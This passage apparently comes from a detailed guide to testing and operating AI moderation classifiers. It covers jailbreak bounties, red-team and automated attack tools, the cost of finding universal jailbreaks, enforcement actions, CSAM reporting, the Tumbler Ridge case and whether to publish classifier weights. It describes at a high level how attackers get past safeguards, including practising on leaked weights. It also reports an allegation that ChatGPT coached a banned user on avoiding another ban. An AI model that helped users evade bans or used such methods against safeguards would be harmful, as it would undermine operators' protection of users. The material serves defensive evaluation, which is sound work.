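| New classifier or threshold | The false-positive rate; earlier fixes | Past failures, harmless traffic, a short round of new attacks |
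| Policy change | Labels in the test set | Relabelled items and a fresh sample of traffic |
| New language, product or group of users | Coverage | New items for that condition |
| Change to the surrounding software | Blocking, streaming, handling of timeouts | End-to-end tests through the public interface |
| Confirmed jailbreak report | Defences against similar attacks | The reported attack, variations on it, harmless look-alikes |
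| Three months without any of these | Defences against newer methods | Fresh attacks |

The tests themselves could run in this order:

1. The operator runs its regression set, which contains every confirmed past failure, both harmful items that got through and harmless ones that the service blocked.
2. Red-teamers or attack programs try new attacks that nobody has used for training.
3. The changed system runs in shadow deployment, so that the operator can compare its flags with those of the current system.
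4. The operator releases the change to a small share of users and keeps the previous version ready.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the first two steps for a chat model tested without its production classifiers. OpenAI checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer work. It also tests the model on a fixed set of attack prompts, half of them written by an attacker program that OpenAI didn't use to generate training data. The prompts from that program are the better guide to future attacks, because developers train on the failures they know about.

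A regression set is good for finding old failures that have come back, but it exaggerates progress. Suppose two versions of a classifier each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated. If the operator tests both on the old version's misses, the old version catches none and the new one catches 90%, although neither is better. OpenAI acknowledges a milder form of this problem. Its attacker programs wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score lower. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If OpenAI built these evaluations the same way, some of the difference comes from the choice of prompts. A fairer comparison would give attackers the same time to develop new attacks against each version.

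Scores from different dates can also differ because the test has changed. OpenAI warns that results from earlier system cards generally aren't comparable with new ones, since its policies, graders and datasets change. An operator that wants to track a trend has to keep the old version of its system and run it on the new test. Mistakes in the test software can also change a score. Less than three weeks after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's results on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

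For each confirmed failure, the operator should record when the report arrived, when staff confirmed it, when they first limited the damage and when a test showed that the fix worked. Without that test, the operator doesn't know whether the fix worked. If 300 varied attempts to get past the fix all failed, that would support a claim that it stops about 99% of such attempts.

To make rollback to a previous version possible, the operator should store the chat model, classifiers, thresholds and policy text together as a single version, because a threshold fits only one classifier and a probe fits only one chat model. Rollback also brings back the older version's weaknesses, so the operator should run the current regression set on that version before redeploying it. If it fails on a severe item, temporarily blocking the affected topic may be safer than rolling back.

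### Monitoring flag rates

Between tests, changes in the flag rate can give an early warning. An operator needs to track the rate separately for each category and language, because a failure in a small group hardly affects the total. Suppose a service flags 0.05% of its 10 million daily exchanges, or about 5,000. If 20,000 of the exchanges are in Tamil and are flagged at the same rate, about 10 of the flags are in Tamil. If an update stopped the classifier from working in Tamil, the total would fall by only 0.2%, while random variation alone typically changes it by about 1.4% from day to day. The Tamil count would drop from about 10 to zero, which would almost never happen by chance.

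A partial failure takes longer to detect. If the Tamil flag rate halved, the operator would expect 5 flags a day instead of 10. But even at the normal rate, about one day in 15 would have 5 or fewer. Over a week, the expected number would fall from 70 to 35, which is well outside random variation.

An operator that follows many rates will also get alarms by chance. Ten categories in four languages give 40 rates. If an alarm goes off whenever a rate is more than two standard deviations from its average, the operator will get nearly two chance alarms a day. At three standard deviations, it will get roughly one every nine days. Chance alarms are harder to predict for rates based on only a few flags.

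The flag rate may rise because of more harmful requests, more false alarms, or a news story that prompts thousands of people to ask about a poison. It may fall because attackers have found a way past the classifier. To help separate these causes, the operator can send the same few hundred test prompts through the service every day. If their scores change, something in the system has changed. If their scores stay the same while the flag rate moves, the traffic has probably changed, and reviewers should read a sample of the flagged content.

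Neither check will find a new attack that raises no flags. To find one, the operator depends on outside reports and on later analysis of conversations and accounts, which Anthropic lists among Fable 5's other defences.

### Bounties, experts, institutes and automated tools

| Method | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Standing bounty | Unexpected methods from many people, for as long as it runs | Harms outside its scope; attacks that cost more than the reward |
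| Outside experts | Difficult attacks that take weeks of skill and special tools | Weaknesses they weren't asked to look for; later changes |
| Government institutes | Weaknesses that testers find faster with access to internal components | Everyday harms such as harassment; most smaller services |
| Automated tools | Old failures that have returned; many variations of known methods | New ideas, and harmful answers that the automatic grader doesn't recognise |

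#### Bounties

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of biology questions. Participants get free access to Anthropic's most advanced model and its live classifiers, so the programme continues to test the system as Anthropic updates it. The programme also tests whether Anthropic's monitoring can detect the participants' attacks.

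OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) was narrower, covering the model only in the Codex desktop application. It offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that got the model to answer all five biology questions without triggering moderation. Someone who needed two prompts, or got four answers, could receive only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme that includes newer models, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

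Neither company publishes the number of reports, the hours participants spent or the rewards it paid under these standing programmes. Participants in both must sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's need its permission to discuss even jailbreaks it has fixed. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that outsiders can't tell which reports OpenAI has accepted or why. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a lack of known jailbreaks reflects a robust system or an unpopular or badly paid bounty. The most recent public results that include both effort and outcome appear to be from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who reported in January 2026 that participants had found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours.

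#### Outside experts and government institutes

Experts can get past a defence that withstood a large bounty, as they did with Anthropic's two-stage cascade, and they may need less time if they can study it from inside. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. The institute says its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. A real attacker wouldn't have this access, so most attackers would probably need longer than these testers.

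In 2026 the Institute tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem in the deployed system.

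Less information is available about testing by CAISI, the American institute. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't report how long they tried, what they attempted or whether any attacks succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws on a public contest that CAISI studied with the UK institute and the security company Gray Swan, but the contest concerned attacks on AI agents, so its results can't replace a test of a moderation classifier.

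#### Automated tools

The simplest automated tools replay known attacks. garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, sends a model prompts from a library of attack types and uses automatic detectors to judge the replies. An operator can run it before every release at little cost. A clean result means that the detectors found no successful attacks among those prompts.

Other tools develop attacks against the system under test. OpenAI says intensive automated red-teaming found universal jailbreaks, which it used to improve the safeguards around GPT-5.6. It tests Astra with attacker programs that read each answer and adjust their strategy over several turns. It reports how often the model withstands every attack in a given number of attempts. This measure is closer to what a persistent attacker would experience than an average over single prompts. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute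 introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Difficult attacks may therefore take less effort as others automate the same work.

### The cost of finding a failure

Critics can reasonably ask what this testing proves. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and Anthropic writes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. Finding a weakness in the next round would therefore only confirm expectations, and a better attacker might still succeed even if that round found nothing.

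Testing can measure how much effort a failure takes to find. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into their basic components, had a program recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It then estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Someone could probably break each of the four models, but the difference of more than 200 times between the lowest and highest estimates matters to a person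 choosing between them.

Low cost estimates are more reliable than high ones. A successful attack proves that the cost is no higher than what the attacker spent, but a failed search doesn't prove that a better attacker would have to spend more. FAR.AI cautions that its figures assume a low-effort attacker and that, for some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks roughly tenfold. Its definition also excludes narrow methods, such as the one that led to Fable 5's suspension a few weeks earlier.

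Estimates in hours need similar care. In the UK institute's comparison of two systems released six months apart, the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. But the 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, so fixing that weakness alone might account for much of the increase. The time also varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies (2025), who works at the institute, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. An operator that moderates harassment or fraud therefore can't assume that the estimate for biology applies to its own safeguards.

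The cost of discovery also matters less if the method keeps working. An attacker who spends $14,000 on a jailbreak that lasts 200 days pays $70 per day of use, and sharing it lowers the cost per user. If the operator fixes it after a week, the cost is $2,000 per day. Quick repair does little against someone who needs only one afternoon of answers, but it makes sustained misuse much more expensive. An operator that takes months to fix what its testers report would gain more from faster repairs than from another round of tests.

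## Acting on what the classifier flags

A research prototype usually just labels content, whereas a deployed service must also decide what to do about each flag. Depending on the response, a wrong flag may lead to a user rephrasing a question or to police visiting someone's home, so the choice of action matters as much as the threshold for flagging.

### Choosing an action

| Action | When it fits | What a wrong flag costs |
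|---|---|---|
| Block the message or answer | The text clearly breaks the policy and would do harm as soon as someone read it | A harmless request goes unanswered |
| Give a limited answer | The subject is legitimate but some details are dangerous | The user learns less than they needed |
| Pass the request to another model | The score is middling and a slower model could settle the matter | Delay and computation |
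| Warn the user | The user may not know the rule, or may stop when reminded of it | An unfounded accusation |
| Offer help | The user seems to be in danger, or afraid of what they might do | An unneeded helpline number |
| Queue for human review | The next step would be serious, or automatic checks disagree | Reviewers' time and some of the user's privacy |
| Restrict the account | The user has broken the rules repeatedly, or once very gravely | The user loses access to the service and their work on it |
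| Report to an authority | The law requires it, or someone is at risk of serious harm | An innocent person faces an investigation |

Similar messages can call for opposite actions. A person describing abuse they suffered as a child may use many of the same words as someone looking for abusive images, but it would be cruel to respond to the survivor with a warning and then a suspension. Business Standard reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have commissioned guidance on how to respond when people disclose abuse to AI systems.

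Restricting an account needs more evidence than blocking a message, because errors accumulate. Suppose a service suspends anyone who collects three flags in a year. A harmless user who sends 1,000 messages in that year, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, has a 39% chance of at least one flag and a 1.4% chance of three or more. Among a million such users, the service would wrongly suspend about 14,000. Real errors cluster among certain users, so a chemistry teacher would run a much higher risk than this and most other people a lower one. Having a person read the flagged messages before a suspension can catch many of these mistakes.

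The operator also has to know which user sent a flagged request. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may send all its customers' requests through one account. OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* recommends attaching a stable identifier to each customer's requests. The identifier is made by hashing (scrambling) the customer's email address or username to keep it private. This reduces the chance that one customer's misuse will disrupt access for the whole company.

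### The reviewers' workload

The service in the threshold example, with 10 million exchanges a day and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, gets about 14,000 flags a day. At two minutes per flag, reviewing them all takes 28,000 minutes, or 58 eight-hour shifts. Since flags arrive seven days a week and reviewers work five, the operator would need about 82 reviewers, before allowing for breaks, training or second opinions. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the same service would get about 508,000 flags a day, which would take about 2,100 shifts to review.

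Most operators would therefore let software handle routine flags without human review. Suppose this service sends its reviewers 700 flags for severe harms, 300 appeals and a random sample of 500 from all flags each day. Reviewing these 1,500 items would take about six shifts. The random sample shows how often the automatic actions are right. If the true precision is 64%, a sample of 500 will usually give an estimate within about 4 percentage points.

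Flagged items wait for reviewers in a priority queue. Sorting it by the classifier's score alone would put a near-certain insult ahead of a probable threat to kill someone, so the operator should also consider how bad the harm would be and how soon it could happen. If 50 reviewers can read 12,000 items a day and 14,000 arrive, the backlog grows by 2,000 a day, and in a strictly ordered queue reviewers never get to the items at the bottom. The operator then has to hire more people, send fewer items to review, or set a maximum wait after which an automatic decision stands.

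Appeals let users challenge a decision, ideally before a reviewer who didn't make it. They matter most for suspensions, because users usually just rephrase a blocked question. The share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of how many decisions are wrong, since people who did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. Suppose the service wrongly blocks about 5,000 exchanges and rightly blocks 9,000, and users appeal 100 of the wrong blocks and 50 of the right ones. Reviewers who judged every case correctly would overturn 67% of the appeals, although only 36% of the blocks were wrong.

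Reviewers' decisions can also serve as new training labels and regression tests, mostly for false alarms. The operator needs reports from the people who received harmful content to learn what the classifier missed.

### DoorDash's SafeChat

*SafeChat*, a conference talk by Pereira published in August 2026, describes how the delivery company DoorDash turns scores into actions. Its customers and couriers exchange more than 4 million chat messages, over 400,000 calls and 200,000 images a day. These exchanges are between people, not between a person and a chatbot, but the enforcement problem is much the same. DoorDash wants to deliver each chat message only after classifying it as safe, and the two people may be in contact for only a few minutes.

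Human review before delivery would be impractical. Pereira puts the unsafe share of messages at a small single-digit percentage. If it were 2%, reviewers would have 80,000 unsafe messages to read each day. At two minutes each, that would take 333 eight-hour shifts, and any safe messages flagged by mistake would add to the total.

DoorDash instead uses a cascade. A small classifier, trained on the company's own data, usually responds in under 100 milliseconds and clears more than 90% of messages. If its unsafe score is above 0.5, a language model scores the message separately for qualities such as threat, profanity and sexual content. These scores lead to one of four responses:

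- For low severity, such as swearing, the software censors the word and delivers the message.
- For medium severity, such as an insult, it blocks the message.
- For high severity, such as a threat, it also offers the affected person a free cancellation of the order.
- For very high severity, it blocks the message, cancels the order, warns the offender and takes the affected person out of the exchange.

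Pereira argues that a model should give severity scores rather than a yes-or-no answer, because the team can then move thresholds or add categories without rebuilding the system. Speech requires different actions because the other person has already heard a sentence by the time the software transcribes it. DoorDash can only end the call and either cancel the order or offer to cancel it.

When a customer complains about an abusive message that got through, support staff pass it to the engineers, who work out which stage missed it. In one case, the small first-stage classifier was clearing insults written as abbreviations. The language model might have recognized them, but they never reached it, so the team collected more examples and retrained the classifier. The team also added a category for disrespect because customers were complaining about messages that didn't fit the existing categories.

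Complaints were poor training data at first because people tend to report only the worst messages. The first classifier was trained on very bad messages and harmless ones, so its scores were almost all high or low. To add examples of intermediate severity, the team used data scored by a commercial moderation service that was too slow for live chat. By the time of the talk, the classifier was in its ninth version.

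DoorDash later turned the design into a platform where other teams can build their own moderation workflows without writing code. Before a workflow goes live, a team can run it on past data and have people mark each result as right or wrong. Pereira considers about 1,000 examples enough, because when DoorDash asked people to judge more, they began to answer carelessly. An operator that expects a reviewer to judge 240 items in a shift should probably check the later judgments for carelessness.

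Pereira reports that incidents involving verbal abuse fell by roughly half after the company introduced SafeChat. There was no control group, so other changes at the company may have contributed. The figure also leaves out harmless messages that the system blocked. But unlike an F1 score, it measures harm to users.

### Review tools for smaller services

Few companies can build a platform like DoorDash's. Tech Policy Press reports that organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they can't evaluate them or work out how to integrate them. François and colleagues write that people who work on platform safety and people who work on responsible AI often fail to share tools and methods that would help both, because they use different terms and risk frameworks.

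ROOST's free review tool, Coop, is meant to fill part of this gap. It provides review queues, automated enforcement rules, analytics and appeals, and can send reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). An operator could connect a classifier, write a rule that automatically handles the clearest cases, and send the rest to a review queue. Coop also shows a model card for each outside classifier it includes, leaving fields blank where the maker has disclosed nothing.

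Each service has to run the software on its own machines and supply the policy and trained reviewers, which will often cost more than the software would have.

### From a flag to a child-abuse report

Child sexual abuse material has the most developed reporting process, partly because possessing it is a crime in most countries and NCMEC runs a line for reporting it. OpenAI's image classifier is free, but according to ROOST, the company approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* adds that people must check the results and that OpenAI won't give access to individual developers who aren't trained in this kind of review.

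Reporting every flag automatically would be unwise, because reviewers at one partner company confirmed only 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

Combining these conditions with OpenAI's guide for developers gives the following process:

1. Hash matching identifies known images, and the classifier gives other images a risk score.
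2. The scores set the order in which trained reviewers examine the images.
3. When reviewers confirm abuse, the service reports it to NCMEC, with details such as IP addresses and device identifiers that help investigators find the suspect and the right jurisdiction.
4. The service keeps records for later police requests and acts against the account. It also watches for banned users who return.
5. If a child is in immediate danger, staff contact the emergency services.

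The guide advises each service to write this down in advance in a response playbook that sets out who reviews reports, who can penalise users and how staff escalate urgent cases. It also recommends training and a well-being programme for reviewers. Rodriguez and colleagues note that classifiers can also reduce the number of traumatic images that investigators have to see.

OpenAI is adding a warning in ChatGPT for people who try to find abusive material. According to Newsroom America, the company will remove the conversation and pause the account for 24 hours while keeping specialist support available. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. OpenAI has said that its child safety team reports all abuse material, so the milder steps presumably apply to users who try to obtain it rather than those who upload it.

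ROOST writes that a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of abuse reports, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. A rise in reports may therefore mean that more companies are looking for abuse, rather than that there is more of it.

### The Tumbler Ridge dispute

No comparable process exists for alarming conversations about violence, and companies largely set their own rules for when to tell the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities". The company banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, according to the police, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, before committing suicide.

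OpenAI doesn't dispute the flag, the ban or the decision against a referral. In a statement quoted in The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, it said it had considered contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but had found no credible or imminent planning. Its threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports that the police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the shootings. It also cites a Wall Street Journal account, based on unnamed sources, that about a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police.

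Other claims remain allegations. In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). That month, a Mother Jones investigation raised doubts about the ban. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says ChatGPT reportedly gave the shooter tips on avoiding another ban, which suggests the shooter kept using the service. The Canadian government said the investigation raised "serious questions", and the investigation's author was still waiting for answers from OpenAI, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*.

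OpenAI has serious reasons for setting a high threshold for referring users to the police. It told CityNews that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). People also use chatbots to write violent fiction or talk about thoughts they would never act on. If they expect their words to reach the police, some who need help may stop asking for it.

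The number of mistaken referrals could be very large. Suppose 5,000 accounts a year contain conversations as alarming as these, and five of their owners go on to attack someone. Referring every account would give the police 1,000 reports for each attacker. If reviewers could pick out 500 accounts that included four of the five, the police would get 125 reports for each attacker identified, and the fifth would go unreported. These numbers are invented, but any referral rule for rare violence involves the same trade-off between mistaken reports and missed attackers.

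Even so, it is hard to defend requiring an imminent risk in every case. The flag came about eight months before the attack, when even a real plan might not have looked imminent. A ban doesn't reduce the danger by itself, and the operator can no longer monitor the person unless it detects their return under a new account.

The value of a referral also depends on what the police already know. They had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, which OpenAI may not have known. A report from the company might have led them to connect it with those visits. But the visits had not prevented the attack, and nobody can know whether another warning would have. How much a referral intrudes on the user depends on how the police respond, since checking existing records is far less intrusive than sending officers to a house.

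After the shooting, OpenAI said it was reviewing when to refer users to the police, while trying to avoid "unintended consequences from overly broad referrals". Townhall's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Mass Shooter for Violent Content* (2026) reports that the Canadian government could consider rules on when AI companies must report potential threats. Such rules would leave companies with less to decide, but staff would still have to judge from a conversation whether a threat was real.

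## Deciding what to publish

Outsiders can't judge a company's rule for calling the police without knowing how many accounts the company flags for violence and how often its reviewers are wrong. They also lack the information to judge most of a moderation stack. An operator can publish some components without publishing the rest.

| Component | What outsiders can check | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
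| Policy | Whether a block followed the rules; whether test labels match them | A clearer idea of what lies just inside the permitted side |
| Weights | Error rates on any test set, at any threshold, for as long as someone keeps a copy | A private copy to practise on |
| Training data | Wrong labels, missing languages, overlap with public tests | Subjects and phrasings the classifier never saw, and sometimes the harmful text itself |
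| Code | Faults around the classifier, such as a late stop | The same faults, if the attacker finds them first |
| Thresholds | With the weights, the error rates at the setting the service uses | With the weights, the exact score an attack must stay below; otherwise little |
| Error rates | How well the service works for different users | The languages and categories where it is weakest |
| Attack results | How much effort earlier attacks took | Any published method that still works |

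Of everything a developer could publish, the weights help an attacker most. If a classifier catches 99.9% of the ways an attacker rewords a request, an attacker with a local copy can score 10,000 rewordings and expect about 10 to pass, without sending anything to the service. On a hosted service, the same search would produce about 9,990 flags, and the operator would probably close the account long before it finished. Keeping the threshold secret helps little once the weights are public, because the attacker can send the rewordings with the lowest scores. The attack can still fail if the chat model refuses or another safeguard catches it.

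Some data, such as images of child abuse and personal information in production conversations, has to stay private whatever the effect on security. François and colleagues report that even researchers who work on child safety struggle to share datasets, because the law gives them no clear protection.

### The case for openness

François and colleagues argue that openness improves safety because outsiders can examine a system, developers can fix problems locally, and people from different cultures can help oversee it. Most of the 20 content filters they surveyed are only partly open. Sixteen have public weights, but the survey lists public training data for only four. A researcher who has the weights can repeat a test and find that a classifier fails on some group's speech, but finding out why usually requires the training data as well.

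Local adaptation would help most with language. Thirteen of the 20 filters support only English. WildGuard, one of the thirteen, caught almost none of the harmful Tamil texts in RabakBench. Because its weights and training data are public, a Tamil-speaking team could translate the examples and retrain it, whereas customers of a closed service that fails in Tamil can only complain or leave. François and colleagues point to Google research on adapting language models into custom classifiers with a few hundred examples.

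An operator that runs its own copy also decides when the classifier changes, and it doesn't have to send users' messages to another company.

Shared tools save work too. In Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*, Juliet Shen, ROOST's head of product, describes safety engineers who had to build the same basic tools from scratch at every company. ROOST wants safety infrastructure to be "open, shared, and auditable", according to its statement of purpose, *Safety for Everyone*. Bertucio explains in *Open by Design* that ROOST's software detects, labels and routes content but doesn't contain a platform's own signals or decision logic. An attacker who reads the published code for a review queue therefore doesn't learn which accounts go into it.

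Publishing code doesn't ensure that anyone inspects it. ROOST's *Releasing and consuming open source* says that a free tool becomes reliable only with maintenance and user feedback. Tech Policy Press' *ROOST reminds us why open source tools matter* adds that a flaw in a neglected component can spread to every product that uses it.

### The case for withholding

Sharma and colleagues write in a footnote to their paper on Anthropic's weapons classifiers that they "omit certain details to preserve system security". They still publish a good deal, including the constitutions, the training loss, the increase in refusals and the added compute. Another laboratory could build a similar classifier from the paper, but it would need Anthropic's own classifier, threshold and traffic to confirm that the classifier refuses only 0.38 percentage points more traffic.

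Anthropic has a stronger reason to withhold details than most operators, because an attacker could reuse one working method for a whole weapons project. François and colleagues concentrated on accidental harm and misuse by people with little skill, and left attacks by motivated, experienced adversaries largely outside their scope. Their case for openness therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's footnote. It applies better to a classifier for insults, where keeping the weights secret protects little because people can already evade the classifier by rewording a message a few times.

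François and colleagues also cite the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which says most security experts think publishing tools useful for both attack and defence does more good than harm. One reason CISA gives is that attackers often get such tools anyway. That reason is weaker for the weights of a closed classifier, which attackers can't get unless someone leaks or steals them.

But an operator could also use Anthropic's sentence to hide a weak test or an embarrassing error rate, and readers couldn't tell whether the security concern was real. Citing security is more convincing when the operator names what it has left out and explains how an attacker could use it. That would be hard to do for a false-positive rate, for example, which gives an attacker almost no help in getting a harmful request through.

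### Secret designs and learned classifiers

Security engineers have long distrusted defences that depend on secrecy. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) traces this to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in the 19th century that a military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Modern encryption follows this principle. The method is public, and only the key, a short random number, is secret. The paper objects to secrecy as the main protection but accepts it as one measure among many, and it doesn't call for engineers to disclose every detail.

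Unlike an encryption system, a learned classifier has no separate key. The operator would keep its weights secret, but the weights also determine how it works. An operator can replace a leaked encryption key in seconds, whereas replacing a classifier's weights means training it again, and a new version trained on similar data may fail on the same attack.

Keeping the weights secret also gives much weaker protection than keeping an encryption key secret. At a billion guesses a second, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. If a classifier misses one reworded attack in 1,000, an attacker will need about 1,000 attempts on average, whether or not the weights are public. When the weights are secret, the attacker has to make those attempts where the operator can see them, so secrecy helps little unless the operator watches for repeated attempts and acts on them.

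An operator can measure how much its defence depends on secrecy by giving one red team the classifier's weights and threshold, and another only access to the public service. If the first team finds a universal jailbreak in 2 hours and the second needs 40, a leak would remove most of the protection. If they need 30 and 40 hours, publishing the weights would weaken the protection much less. Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme partly did this, since participants received a description of the defence. An operator could publish how long each team took without revealing either attack.

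### Perspective API

Researchers who rely on a hosted classifier risk losing access to it. Google's Jigsaw unit launched Perspective API, a comment-scoring service, in 2017. It was free, covered 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool.

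In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen are critiques, and 83 test Perspective against other classifiers. The other 140 use its scores as measurements: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rescore the same texts to check these results, or score new texts with the same tool.

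Evaluations that used Perspective were already difficult to repeat because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a well-known set of prompts for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. This cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%, so it must have fallen from about 20,000 to about 10,000, although the text was identical. A researcher who scored a new model's output with the later version and compared it with a published score from the earlier one could have credited the new model with an improvement that came from the change in Perspective. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models in another benchmark, HELM.

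Perspective's users couldn't see some of the design choices behind their scores. Perspective read only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its published documentation didn't mention. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, but its annotators could apply the label if either condition held. The code would have revealed the character limit, and the full labelling instructions, compared with the definition, the mismatch.

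Outsiders can still learn a lot by sending text to a closed service. Achara and Chhabra compared how often four services flagged comments about different groups of people. OpenAI's service had the largest gaps between groups, and all four did worst on comments that mentioned sexual orientation. Google Cloud's service treated groups almost as equally as a program that assigned labels at random. Random labels are useless for moderation, however, so equal treatment alone does not show that a service moderates well.

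Finding the cause of a gap is harder. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. The Hindi annotators may have been more tolerant or had different instructions, or the training data may have contained too few Hindi insults. Jigsaw didn't publish enough about its annotation for outsiders to tell which.

To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The archive contains record identifiers and scores but not the texts, which protects the people who wrote them, but some of the original posts may no longer be available. Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same material, but not to find out how Perspective would have scored new text, such as a reworded insult.

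The researchers also ask Jigsaw to release the model versions and labelling guidelines. The security argument against release will be weaker once Perspective closes, because there will be no live service left to evade. Jigsaw could instead hand the project to another organization, as Meta did in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons.

#### Keeping results repeatable

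Researchers who moved to another hosted service would have the same problem. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" in its moderation service. Achara and Chhabra warn that an update could change their results too, and suggest rerunning their reworded comments on each new version.

When a classifier reads its policy at run time, its results depend on the policy text and the template around it as well as the weights. A researcher who reports only "gpt-oss-safeguard-20b" therefore hasn't given others enough to repeat the test, even though the weights are public. Hartmann and colleagues note that developers rarely keep track of policy and template versions.

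Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. longform.social's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* praises gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that can "never be withdrawn or rolled back". But if someone finds a serious weakness, OpenAI can't repair the copies already in use, although it can publish a better version.

A closed service could avoid much of the trouble by returning an exact version number with each score and keeping old versions available for a few years. The version number would be of little use to attackers, but they could practise on the old versions, so the operator could restrict access to those versions to registered researchers.

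Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's failures are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published model cards, training data and its own tests for bias. Other operators might conclude that publishing less attracts less criticism. Readers should therefore check what a service's competitors have published before counting its published faults against it.

### Between open and closed

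Large companies already publish more than a list of products but less than their model weights. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists methods that serve different purposes, including system cards, enforcement reports, a red-teaming network, bug bounties and work with the American and British AI institutes.

**System cards** describe a model and its safeguards at launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, for example, explains that a monitor checks each finished image before the user sees it and blocks those that break the policy. It also reports that OpenAI has changed its tests to focus on real harm instead of whether an image matches a category. A reader can learn how the parts fit together from this, but not how often the monitor is wrong.

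Model cards can also include error rates. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for the classifier that looks for new images of child abuse, and this card shows lower recall for images tagged as showing Black children. OpenAI disclosed this serious weakness without releasing the weights to the public, and services that use the classifier can now take it into account.

**Aggregate reports.** OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub publishes results such as how often its models produce harmful content and how easily people can bypass their safeguards. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes the company as saying that the hub gives results on an ongoing basis, while system cards cover a model at launch. These results are for chat models, so they don't give a moderation classifier's precision or false-positive rate. Enforcement reports don't show how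 accurate a classifier is either. If a company banned 10,000 accounts last quarter and 5,000 this quarter, it may have had fewer abusers, a higher threshold or a broken classifier.

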